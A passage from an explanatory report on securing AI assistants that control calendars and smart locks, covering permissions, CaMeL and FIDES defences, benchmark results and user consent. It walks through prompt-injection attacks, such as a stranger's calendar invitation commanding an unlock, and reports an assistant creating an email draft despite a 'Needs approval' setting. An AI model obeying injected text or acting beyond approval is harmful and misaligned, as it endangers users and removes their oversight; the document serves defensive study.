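meaning that every permission the plan needs is already in the grant. A door code and a single remote unlocking would both get the plumber in. The code needs a broader permission, so the assistant should prefer the unlocking, even if the code is more convenient. If no adequate plan fits, it should ask for a specific addition or offer a more modest result.

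This can be hard to apply when plans expose different things. One plan might show the assistant more of the tenant's calendar than another but send less of it to an outside company, so neither is narrower in every respect. The assistant may also have to explore before it knows which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising this exploration separately, with less access than the final action requires.

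### Permitted actions can still be wrong

If the person who rings the tenant's doorbell at 15:04 is a burglar and not the plumber, rule 2 still allows the assistant to open the door, because the action, the resource, the time and the number of openings are all as she intended. Sharma and Grossman accept that AC4A has the same limit. It can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent does the right thing.

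A further condition can reduce this risk. The lock company could require the visitor to enter a one-time number that the tenant has given the plumber, or to look at the doorbell camera before the door opens. But each condition needs a sensor or a person to check it, and adding conditions makes it more likely that a genuine plumber will be locked out.

Permissions that are acceptable separately can also cause harm in combination. Busy times reveal little while only the assistant can see them. If the tenant later let the assistant message the plumber too, it could tell him, or someone posing as him, which hours she would be out. A policy that checks one action at a time would allow the assistant to read the busy times and to send the message.

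### Services that offer only coarse access

A precise policy is of little use if the service can't enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records both limits correctly, but then gives the agent a general token for sending mail. The mail service finds the token valid and would deliver any message to anyone, even though every component is working as designed.

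Developers also ask for more access than a task needs. Google tells them to choose the narrowest scope possible, partly because users grant such requests more readily. But Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists full calendar access as a requirement for creating an event, and a narrower scope for creating a reminder with the same connector. Cronofy, a scheduling company, asks every individual user for permission to store attachments in Google Drive, even those who will never attach a file, because, it explains, Google's marketplace allows an app only one set of scopes. An app with one fixed set can't ask for less when the task is simple, though the excess in Cronofy's case is small because the permission covers only files that Cronofy uploads itself.

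Sometimes a narrower permission doesn't exist. In *More granualar calendar permissions (free/busy)*, sebastianheil (2021) asked Microsoft for a permission limited to free/busy times. Another developer replied that many customers wanted to let outside companies edit calendars without seeing attachments and meeting notes, but that Microsoft's basic permission allowed only reading.

When a service doesn't offer narrow enough permissions, an intermediary program can enforce the limits. The tenant's lock company, for example, may offer only a token that opens every door in her account at any time. The intermediary can hold this token without giving the assistant a copy, check each request against her four rules, and pass on only those that comply. If a calendar has no free/busy permission, the intermediary can read the events and return only the times. But it must be trustworthy, since it holds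 the broad token and sees the event titles. It must also be the assistant's only way to reach the lock, so the assistant must have no access to the buttons in the lock app.

The intermediary also needs information about what each action causes. A policy that lets the assistant control plugs would also let it open a door through the spare plug from the Wyze forum. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which describe everything an operation can read, send or change, including indirectly. A contract for that plug would have to include its effect on the lock. The owner linked the plug to the lock himself in another company's app, so neither the plug's maker nor Google could have included that effect in advance. The contract would also need updating whenever he changed his rules.

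## Can an assistant be built so that outside text cannot trigger an action?

The plumber policy limits what the tenant's assistant can do, but a stranger's message could still influence how the assistant uses its remaining permissions. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given the content of messages, web pages or invitations. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

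Ordinary software carries results between the two models. It might store the quarantined model's summary of an email as "summary 1". The privileged model can then have the software display summary 1 without receiving its text. An email that manipulates the quarantined model can only make it return a false answer.

### A program written from the request alone

A false answer from the quarantined model can still do harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can put text in the notes can't give the assistant a different task, but he can make the quarantined model return his address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the attacker the document.

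CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that the paper introduced, is meant to prevent this as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a line depends on the meaning of outside text, the interpreter sends that text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
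3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. For example, a policy might allow emails to recipients the user already trusts and require her approval for anyone else.

The interpreter is a reference monitor that checks both where the data came from and the action the program attempts. CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities", but they describe data and don't grant authority the way Hardy's capabilities do.

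In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. Unlike a filter, this guarantee doesn't require any model to recognise an attack. It assumes that the request comes from the user, that the tool descriptions can be trusted and that the interpreter has no gaps. Protecting against false values also requires correct labels and suitable policies.

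The design could also help keep the tenant's encrypted calendar private. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller than the planning model and might run on the user's device. A company that runs the planning model in the cloud would then receive the tenant's request but not her appointments.

### Tracing a malicious invitation

Suppose the tenant tells her assistant at breakfast, "Let the plumber in at the time in my calendar." A stranger who knows about the visit has already sent her an invitation, which her calendar added automatically. The invitation has "plumber" in its title, a start time of 11:00, when her flat will be empty, and a command to unlock the door immediately.

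When an ordinary assistant searches the calendar, its model reads the invitation in the same text as the tenant's request. The model may treat the stranger's command in the invitation as the tenant's own and unlock the door.

In an assistant built like CaMeL, the planning model sees only her sentence and might write this program:

```
visit = find_event("plumber", day="today")
start = ask_reader("When does this start?", visit, answer="time")
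unlock("front door", at=start)
```

The stranger's text reaches only the quarantined model, in the program's second line. Even if that model obeys the command, it has no tool for unlocking the door. The program has no line that unlocks the door immediately, and nothing written in the invitation can add one.

The false time can still cause the door to open. If the search returns the stranger's invitation, the quarantined model correctly extracts the start time of 11:00, and the third line opens the door to an empty flat. The stranger could do this without the hidden command, just by sending an invitation with the wrong time.

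A rule about labels can stop it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe suitable rules for their own system, FIDES. Let *W*(*x*) be everyone who could have written or influenced a value *x*, and *R*(*x*) everyone who may read it. If the software computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*W*(*z*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*) and *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

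The list of possible writers can only grow, and the list of permitted readers can only shrink. A policy for the tenant's front door could require

*W*(action) ∪ *W*(door) ∪ *W*(time) ⊆ {tenant}.

The tenant's request determined the action and the door. The time came from her question and the stranger's invitation, so *W*(time) = {tenant, stranger}, and the interpreter does not unlock the door.

The readers' label protects her calendar. If the policy allows a message only when every recipient belongs to *R*(text), the assistant can't tell the plumber about her medical appointment.

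The rule for the door can also block legitimate visits. If the plumber's company sent the genuine invitation, *W*(time) includes the company, so the door stays locked. The tenant could name the company as a trusted source of appointment times. Limiting that trust to the afternoon of the visit would reduce the harm if somebody took over the company's account.

A stranger could also use the rule to keep the plumber out by sending the tenant a lookalike invitation. If the search returned both that invitation and the tenant's own entry, the quarantined model's answer would carry both labels, even if it chose the right entry. The calendar tool could prevent this by discarding other people's entries before the model reads any. These consequences follow from the rules, but neither CaMeL's developers nor Microsoft's researchers tested them on a lock.

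### How FIDES adapts its plan

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before the assistant reads the calendar. FIDES's planning model works one step at a time, like an ordinary assistant. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The model can open the variable if it needs the content, but the software then labels the model's whole working text as untrusted and can refuse actions with serious consequences. FIDES can thus let an assistant read a stranger's message and explain it to the tenant, but stop the assistant from unlocking her door afterwards.

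The quarantined model can also answer with a yes or no, or with one option from a fixed list. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and add the meeting to her calendar if it finds one. The planning model needs only a yes or no to decide whether to add an event. The answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain a new instruction, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

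However, a one-bit answer can be enough to let an attacker open a door. If the assistant asks the quarantined model whether a message says that the plumber has arrived, and opens the door when the answer is yes, a stranger only has to get the model to answer yes. Limiting the information in an answer reduces the number of outcomes an attacker can choose between, but the remaining ones can still be dangerous.

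Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated apps, with attacks hidden in the data. The workspace tasks involve email, calendars and files. The percentages are the share of ordinary tasks each assistant completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o model when nobody attacked it. The last column gives the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

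| Assistant | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs. When the researchers turned off FIDES's checks, it allowed 21 attacks, because the planning model could then open untrusted variables and continue as usual. FIDES's main advantage over an ordinary assistant with the same kind of checks was that it lost fewer workspace, banking and Slack tasks.

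The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers used the benchmark's attacks to choose their labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A phone maker has no list of attacks to work from and would have to decide which parts of a calendar entry strangers can influence.

How much such protections limit an assistant depends on the task and the model. The researchers counted only 5% of workspace tasks as requiring the assistant to choose its actions after seeing the data, compared with 43.8% of banking tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a model designed for longer reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Both models are old now, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what a current assistant could do.

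### CaMeL with newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 with five models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One co-author, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on CaMeL. The team used separation alone, without policies on data. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 was 13.4 points, which suggests that better planners cope better with the restrictions.

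Most of the failures occurred because the program was fixed before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary assistant can add a step when a result is surprising, but CaMeL can follow only the branches in its program. In some runs, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or another machine, and the program continued as if it had the right data. The tenant's assistant could make a similar mistake if her calendar tool found no visit today and returned tomorrow's.

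Policy checks further reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. With the checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each model, about half as many as with the checks off. The checks blocked every attack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all four AgentDojo suites. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

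Both papers present alternatives to CaMeL and had to adapt or configure it for their tests, so their results may understate what CaMeL's developers could achieve. Only Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with its checks on and off, and their result suggests that strict policies make it much less useful than separation alone. CaMeL's practicality as a defence therefore depends partly on whether a developer can write less restrictive policies that still block the attacks that matter.

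Separation alone stops many attacks. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the user's task would never use. Separation generally defeats such attacks without any policy. For example, the stranger's invitation can't unlock a door if the tenant has only asked for a summary of her day. In the other 47 combinations, the program already contained the steps the attacker needed, as in the request to open the door at the time in the calendar.

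CaMeL's benefit can also be hard to measure on strong models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks against each model in each set-up. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, so adaptive ones might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

### Where outside text still gets through

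Separation is a weak defence when an attacker plants false data instead of a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 23.1% with normal label tracking. A strict version of label tracking, which also tracks how data influences the program's decisions, reduced the rate to 0%. According to the paper, complete policies would be much harder to write for real use than for its tests.

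Even careful tracking can miss private data's influence on an action. Suppose a program records that the tenant is "free" tomorrow, changes the record to "busy" if her private calendar contains an appointment, and messages the plumber only if the record is still "free". If she has no appointment, the program skips the line that changes the record, so CaMeL never labels the record as private. The program then sends the message, and the plumber can tell from its arrival that her calendar is empty. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the same gap with a bank balance.

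They also found a problem outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. When a program fails, ordinary code around the interpreter can run it again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, so repeated attempts could reveal that data one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version avoids this by not retrying failed programs, but they acknowledge that it inherited the gap in tracking.

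The planning model can also write a program that gives the attacker too many choices. In one banking task, the assistant was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let the file's contents determine which one ran. With policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. The separation had technically worked, because the file hadn't added a tool call to the program.

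Outside text can also pass from one agent to another, as in the attack on Gemini. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a comparable system, in which an orchestrator directed the other agents and CaMeL protected each one separately. The orchestrator's program inserted text from a database into its instruction to a second agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted, so the agent emailed private job applications to an outsider.

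The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output, and labels stay with the data as it moves between agents. On the adapted AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by 3.2 percentage points, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

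### Successors to CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built their alternative on a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, untrusted input can affect protected results only by making a program fail to finish or through an explicit exception that a reviewer can see. Their agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But the proof doesn't cover incorrectly labelled sources, and its model of outside tools is simpler than the tools on a real phone.

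*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the division between two models. An agent that reads outside text may still call tools, but labels on what it has read limit which ones. After reading a stranger's invitation, for example, the tenant's assistant could look up a train but not open her door. According to Garby and colleagues, the system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them, compared with seven for CaMeL. Many tasks required data to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow, so a better program wouldn't have helped with those.

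*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to assistants that operate a screen. The average plan had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls on AgentDojo. It also had about 24 branches that depended on a model's answer. If the model reads the screen to answer, text on the screen can influence which branch runs. An assistant that opens the tenant's door by calling one function in the lock app needs a much simpler plan than one that finds and presses the button.

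### The costs of computation and policies

The planning model has to write a program even for a simple request, and the quarantined model may have to run several times. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions for the model. This delay matters little when the assistant prepares for a visit in the morning, but somebody waiting at the door would notice it.

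Developers also have to describe the format of each tool's results. An ordinary model can read a calendar entry to find the time, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code before it sees an entry. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks, and they consider this a modest job that developers do once for each tool.

Writing the policies takes more judgement. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain them. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, because he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service after two decades in application security. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. A lock company could supply the rule that only the resident may choose the opening time, but it can't know in advance which plumbers she trusts.

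CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. The tenant could then require any plan that opens the door to include a later check that it has locked again. A rule that covers only the unlock command can't guarantee this.

### When the message contains the task

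Some useful requests require the assistant to act on outside text. When the tenant tells her assistant to deal with the clinic's message, the planning model has no information about what the clinic wants. It can write a program with a few possible responses, such as confirming the appointment or showing her the message, and let the quarantined model choose among them. This works if the program includes the right response and every option is safe even when an attacker chooses it.

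Randori handles more of these requests through endorsement, an explicit step that marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. The agent needs this step to complete tasks such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. Randori completed noticeably more tasks with endorsement, but both successful attacks were on a task that relied on it. The user asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own.

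Garby and colleagues argue that this case is a limit of information-flow control itself, because several independently built systems have trouble with it. Labels can show that the payment instructions came from the file, but the user had told the agent to use that file, so somebody still has to judge whether the instructions make sense. If the tenant tells her assistant to do whatever her landlord asks in his next message, no label rule can protect her from an unreasonable request sent from his real account.

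A developer can limit what an assistant is able to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving "arbitrary tasks". For example, a home assistant could read messages and suggest a response, but unlock a door only when the resident herself specifies which door and when.

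### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The tenant can't add CaMeL to an assistant that she has already bought, but she can avoid some dangerous combinations of access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the assistant can read private data;
- it reads content that an attacker can influence;
- it can send information outside.

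This kind of theft requires an assistant with access to private data, a way for the attacker to reach the model, and a way to get the data out. Removing any one of the three blocks it.

Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) also covers Meta's related "Agents Rule of Two". Under that rule, an assistant working without supervision should combine at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and outside actions. Meta's rule applies to a door lock better than the trifecta does, because a burglar doesn't need the assistant to send him any data to get the door open.

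Access to a calendar is almost enough to meet the first two conditions, because the tenant's entries are private and a stranger's invitation may add text to them. The assistant meets the third once it can also unlock a door, send a message or open a web address.

She could comply by using two sessions. In the first, the assistant can read her calendar and tell her when the plumber is coming, but can't take outside actions. In the second, it can operate the lock but can't see her calendar or messages, so she types "three o'clock" herself. The stranger's text could still reach the second session if the software copied a summary from the first or if the two sessions shared a memory.

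The two-session approach doesn't need labels, an interpreter or a policy for every tool. But it also prevents the assistant from opening the door at a time the tenant entered in her own calendar, which a label rule could safely allow. She has to read the time in one session and type it into the other herself.

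## When should the assistant have to ask its user?

When the tenant retypes the time herself, no text from a stranger reaches the lock, and she also has to approve the visit. The assistant would save her little work if it involved her this much in every action, but if it never asked, she would discover its mistakes only after the door had opened.

### Four forms of consent

| Form of consent | What the user does | What enforces her decision | Main weakness |
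|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at setup | Reads a permission screen once and agrees | The operating system or the connected service | She decides before she knows what tasks she will give the assistant |
| Rules written in advance | Chooses what the assistant may do, may never do or must ask about | A reference monitor or the service itself | A rule may not suit a case she didn't foresee |
| Approval of each action | Judges every request as it arrives | The software that carries out actions, which waits for her answer | She may get tired and stop reading |
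| Review by another model | Nothing, unless the reviewer refers the question to her | The reviewing model and the software around it | The reviewer can make mistakes that she never sees |

Products often combine these approaches. Muse lets users set permissions in advance and has Sentinel review its actions, but according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase still needs the user's approval.

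A rule protects a user best when the service that controls the resource enforces it. In November 2026, an AI agent bought nine pizzas in a test environment run by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) explains that the agent worked under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that capped spending per transaction and per month. If the bank enforces those limits, a misled agent could still order the wrong pizzas, but it couldn't empty the account. No such service enforced Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

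### What researchers propose and what companies sell

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. It sorts the systems by how users state their wishes, how software turns those wishes into a policy, and how it enforces that policy. The table lists the paper's categories from least to most user control.

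| Stage | Categories |
|---|---|
| Stating a permission | No user choice; ordinary language; security labels; a fixed list of options; structured rules; anything, including a program |
| Deriving the policy | No user input; a model predicts it; a model translates the user's words; ordinary software translates them; the user's version is the policy |
| Enforcing the policy | The agent's own compliance; another company's tool; a reviewing model; code that a model writes for each request; code that a model writes once from the policy; ordinary software; the user |

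Of the 21 systems, twelve reduced the work of writing policies, mostly by accepting ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven expressed policies formally, and twelve enforced policies deterministically, leaving the decision to ordinary software or the user instead of a model. None did all three, and nobody had formally proved that the enforcement code was correct. Only one system treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary, although that is the threat that matters when an assistant sends an encrypted calendar to a company's servers.

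The proposals did worse on revocation. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. If the tenant cancelled the plumber's visit during a long session with one of these two, the assistant would keep its permission until the session ended. Two other systems learned from the user's decisions but did not let her undo what they had learned.

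Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the chatbot Claude, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. These products were generally better at letting users change permissions, but they tended to rely either on frequent prompts or on a reviewing model that users could barely control:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance.
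- Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.
- Codex had a reviewing model that was off by default, but switching it on applied it to every tool in the session.
- Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without that access, but an old one regained it when the user reopened it.

The most worrying result was that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. Its log listed the action as needing no approval, and Claude said that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who chose the same setting for a lock would expect Claude to ask every time.

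Companies change these products often, and the researchers could observe only how they behaved from the outside, so the findings don't describe all current versions. They still show why the tenant should test a new setting on something harmless before she relies on it for her front door.

### When people write their own rules

Rules written in advance should give users control without constant interruptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including calendar tasks, email and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's goals, while the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

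Yan compared three designs. In one, 34 participants approved or refused every action. In another, 44 participants decided on only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, because a model had allowed the other eight in advance. In the third, 35 participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions that no rule covered ran automatically.

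| Result | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when participants had to approve each one and 96.9% when the reviewing model did. Completion was also high when participants wrote rules, but the rules blocked fewer unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than when participants had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and the reviewing model was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the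 study didn't show that they saved time overall, because participants had to spend time writing them.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This left most decisions until the prompts appeared, and participants then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw (67%). Participants who were asked to approve every action allowed only 40% of the unrequested ones.

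This comparison is slightly unfair, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. But the difference remains when everyone is counted. Of the 35 rule writers, 19 (54%) let the assistant read private messages, either by approving the prompt or through an "allow" rule, compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action. Yan's study doesn't show why. Participants might have trusted a request more because they had already set rules, but that is speculation.

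Yan measured departures from the assigned task, not harm, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. All 31 rule writers whom the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the average session took about 11 minutes, so people may behave differently with their own accounts. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

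The categories were also broad. Setting spending to "never" would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. With a policy for one door and one visit, the tenant decides much more in advance, and Yan didn't test rules that specific.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them. A rule also needs reliable enforcement. In a separate test, a model sorted real tools into categories so that software could apply the users' rules. It let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

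### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts may start approving them without reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Suppose the tenant's assistant sends her 20 prompts a day, and she should refuse only one a month. She could easily miss that one among about 600 prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without prompts. Some accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Both the number of prompts and their wording therefore matter, though these figures don't measure how often people approve carelessly, because people are more likely to report an agent that caused trouble.

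Repeated approval can also mislead software that learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work may explain repeated approvals better than growing trust does. If an assistant stopped asking about the front door because the tenant had approved ten earlier visits, it might be relying on approvals she gave only because she was tired.

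Refusals can be ambiguous too. When one practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether this stayed within the limit they had intended. If the tenant refuses to let her assistant unlock the door, the refusal should cover every way of opening it. Otherwise the assistant could create a door code or switch on the plug that triggers the lock.

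*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of prompts. The user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, but she must choose again if the plan changes. "Always allow" reduces interruptions by gradually widening what the agent may do. An agent in a correctly configured sandbox can work without prompts. Software can also ask only about risky actions. In May 2026, the paper described this approach as the only one claimed to offer both high security and low fatigue, but found no product that used it.

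Muse, released in September, seems to use something similar, based on what Meta told Axios. But Muse can ask at the right moments only if its software assesses the risk correctly, and Matt Robb's home address reached a buyer without Muse asking first.

### A confirmation that the assistant can't rewrite

A confirmation prompt protects the tenant only if it describes what will happen. If the assistant's model writes the prompt, a stranger's message can influence the question as well as the action. The model can also make an ordinary mistake, such as naming the flat's front door in the prompt when its request would open the shared street door. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

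How the phone asks for permission also matters. An assistant that can display its own windows could imitate a system message, and one that can operate the screen could press "yes" itself. A user's spoken "yes" can also approve the wrong action if the software applies it to a different question, as SafeBreach demonstrated with Gemini.

A trustworthy confirmation would take both the wording and the button away from the assistant. For the tenant's front door, it could work like this:

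1. The assistant asks the lock company to open the door. The company holds the request and sends its details to the phone's operating system, including the door's registered name, the permitted time, the account making the request and a new random number.
2. The operating system shows these details on a screen that other apps can't cover or operate. For example: "Open Flat 4 front door once, 14:55 to 15:20. Requested by your assistant."
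3. The tenant checks the details and gives her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone's secure hardware signs the details with a private key that the assistant can't use.
5. The lock company checks the signature and opens the door only if the action matches what she approved.

Let *d* be the door, *t* the permitted time, *q* the requester and *r* the random number. The phone produces

*s* = Sign(*k*, (*d*, *t*, *q*, *r*)),

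where *k* is the private key. If the assistant changes the door or the time after the tenant has agreed, the signature no longer matches. The lock company also records *r*, so nobody can use the same approval twice.

Muse has part of this design, because Sentinel asks the user for permission. But the examples Meta gives in *Introducing Muse* (2026) are emails and purchases. A lock company that relied only on Sentinel would have to trust Meta's software. If the phone signed the tenant's approval, the company could check it itself.

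The confirmation should leave out the assistant's explanation, or at least mark it as unverified. "Let the plumber in?" assumes that the person outside is the plumber, even though it sounds more helpful than the system's message. The lock company can verify which account sent the request, but not who is at the door. A live doorbell picture would help the user identify the visitor, if it came from the doorbell and not from the assistant.

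The tenant also has to decide when to confirm. If she confirms in the morning, the plumber can enter while she is in a meeting, but she can't check who has rung. If she waits until the doorbell rings, she can look at the picture, but he may have to stand outside until she answers. For a stranger's visit to an empty flat, waiting for the doorbell is safer. If she doesn't respond, the door should stay locked. A fingerprint proves she touched the phone but not that she read the screen, so confirmations need to be rare enough that she is likely to read them.

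### Sorting the plumber's visit

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to decide which actions need a person's approval. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. The software classifies actions by whether somebody can undo them and how much damage a mistake would cause. For a home, it makes sense to consider physical danger and the effect on other people separately.

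| Action | Can the tenant undo it? | Physical danger | Other people affected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether her front door is locked | There is nothing to undo | None | None | Allow silently |
| Read her busy times for this afternoon | No, but they reveal little | None | None | Allow silently |
| Lock her door after the plumber leaves | Yes | Low | A flatmate without a key | Allow silently |
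| Send the plumber a new time | No | Low, unless it reveals when the flat is empty | The plumber | Confirm the exact text |
| Open her front door once | She can lock it again but can't undo an entry | High | Anyone at home | Confirm with fingerprint, face or PIN |
| Create a permanent door code | She can delete it but can't undo its use | High | Everyone in the flat | Forbid |
| Open the shared street door | She can't undo an entry | High | Neighbours and landlord | Forbid unless the landlord allows it |
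| Open her office | She can't undo an entry | High | Employer and colleagues | Forbid |
| Read the title of her medical appointment | No | None | Possibly the clinic | Forbid |

With this sorting, the tenant gets one prompt for an ordinary visit and another if the plumber needs a new time. "Forbid" applies only to this task, and she can still create a permanent code for the plumber herself in the lock app.

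Risk alone shouldn't determine what the assistant can access. Reading the medical appointment's title poses no physical danger, but the assistant doesn't need the title for the plumber's visit. The assistant shouldn't ask for access that the task doesn't need, because a tired user might approve the request.

For some reversible actions, the assistant could delay instead of showing a prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would work for adding the visit to the tenant's calendar, since she could delete a wrong entry later. It would be a poor safeguard for the door, because she might not look at her phone before the countdown ended.

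### Consent on behalf of other people

The tenant can share her own appointment with her assistant, but a meeting invitation may also contain her colleague's reasons for taking sick leave. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that access to a user's inbox may involve personal data about correspondents who have never used the service. Before enabling such access, the organisations responsible should consider what data the agent needs, their legal basis for using it and how to inform the people affected.

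The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects companies to consider these people too. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said Meta must let "users and the wider public" understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

Meta says it doesn't link information about non-users from external sources to a Meta account, or store it in a way that would reasonably let Meta identify those people. This limits what Meta can do with the information later, but Muse may already have read the invitation and acted on it.

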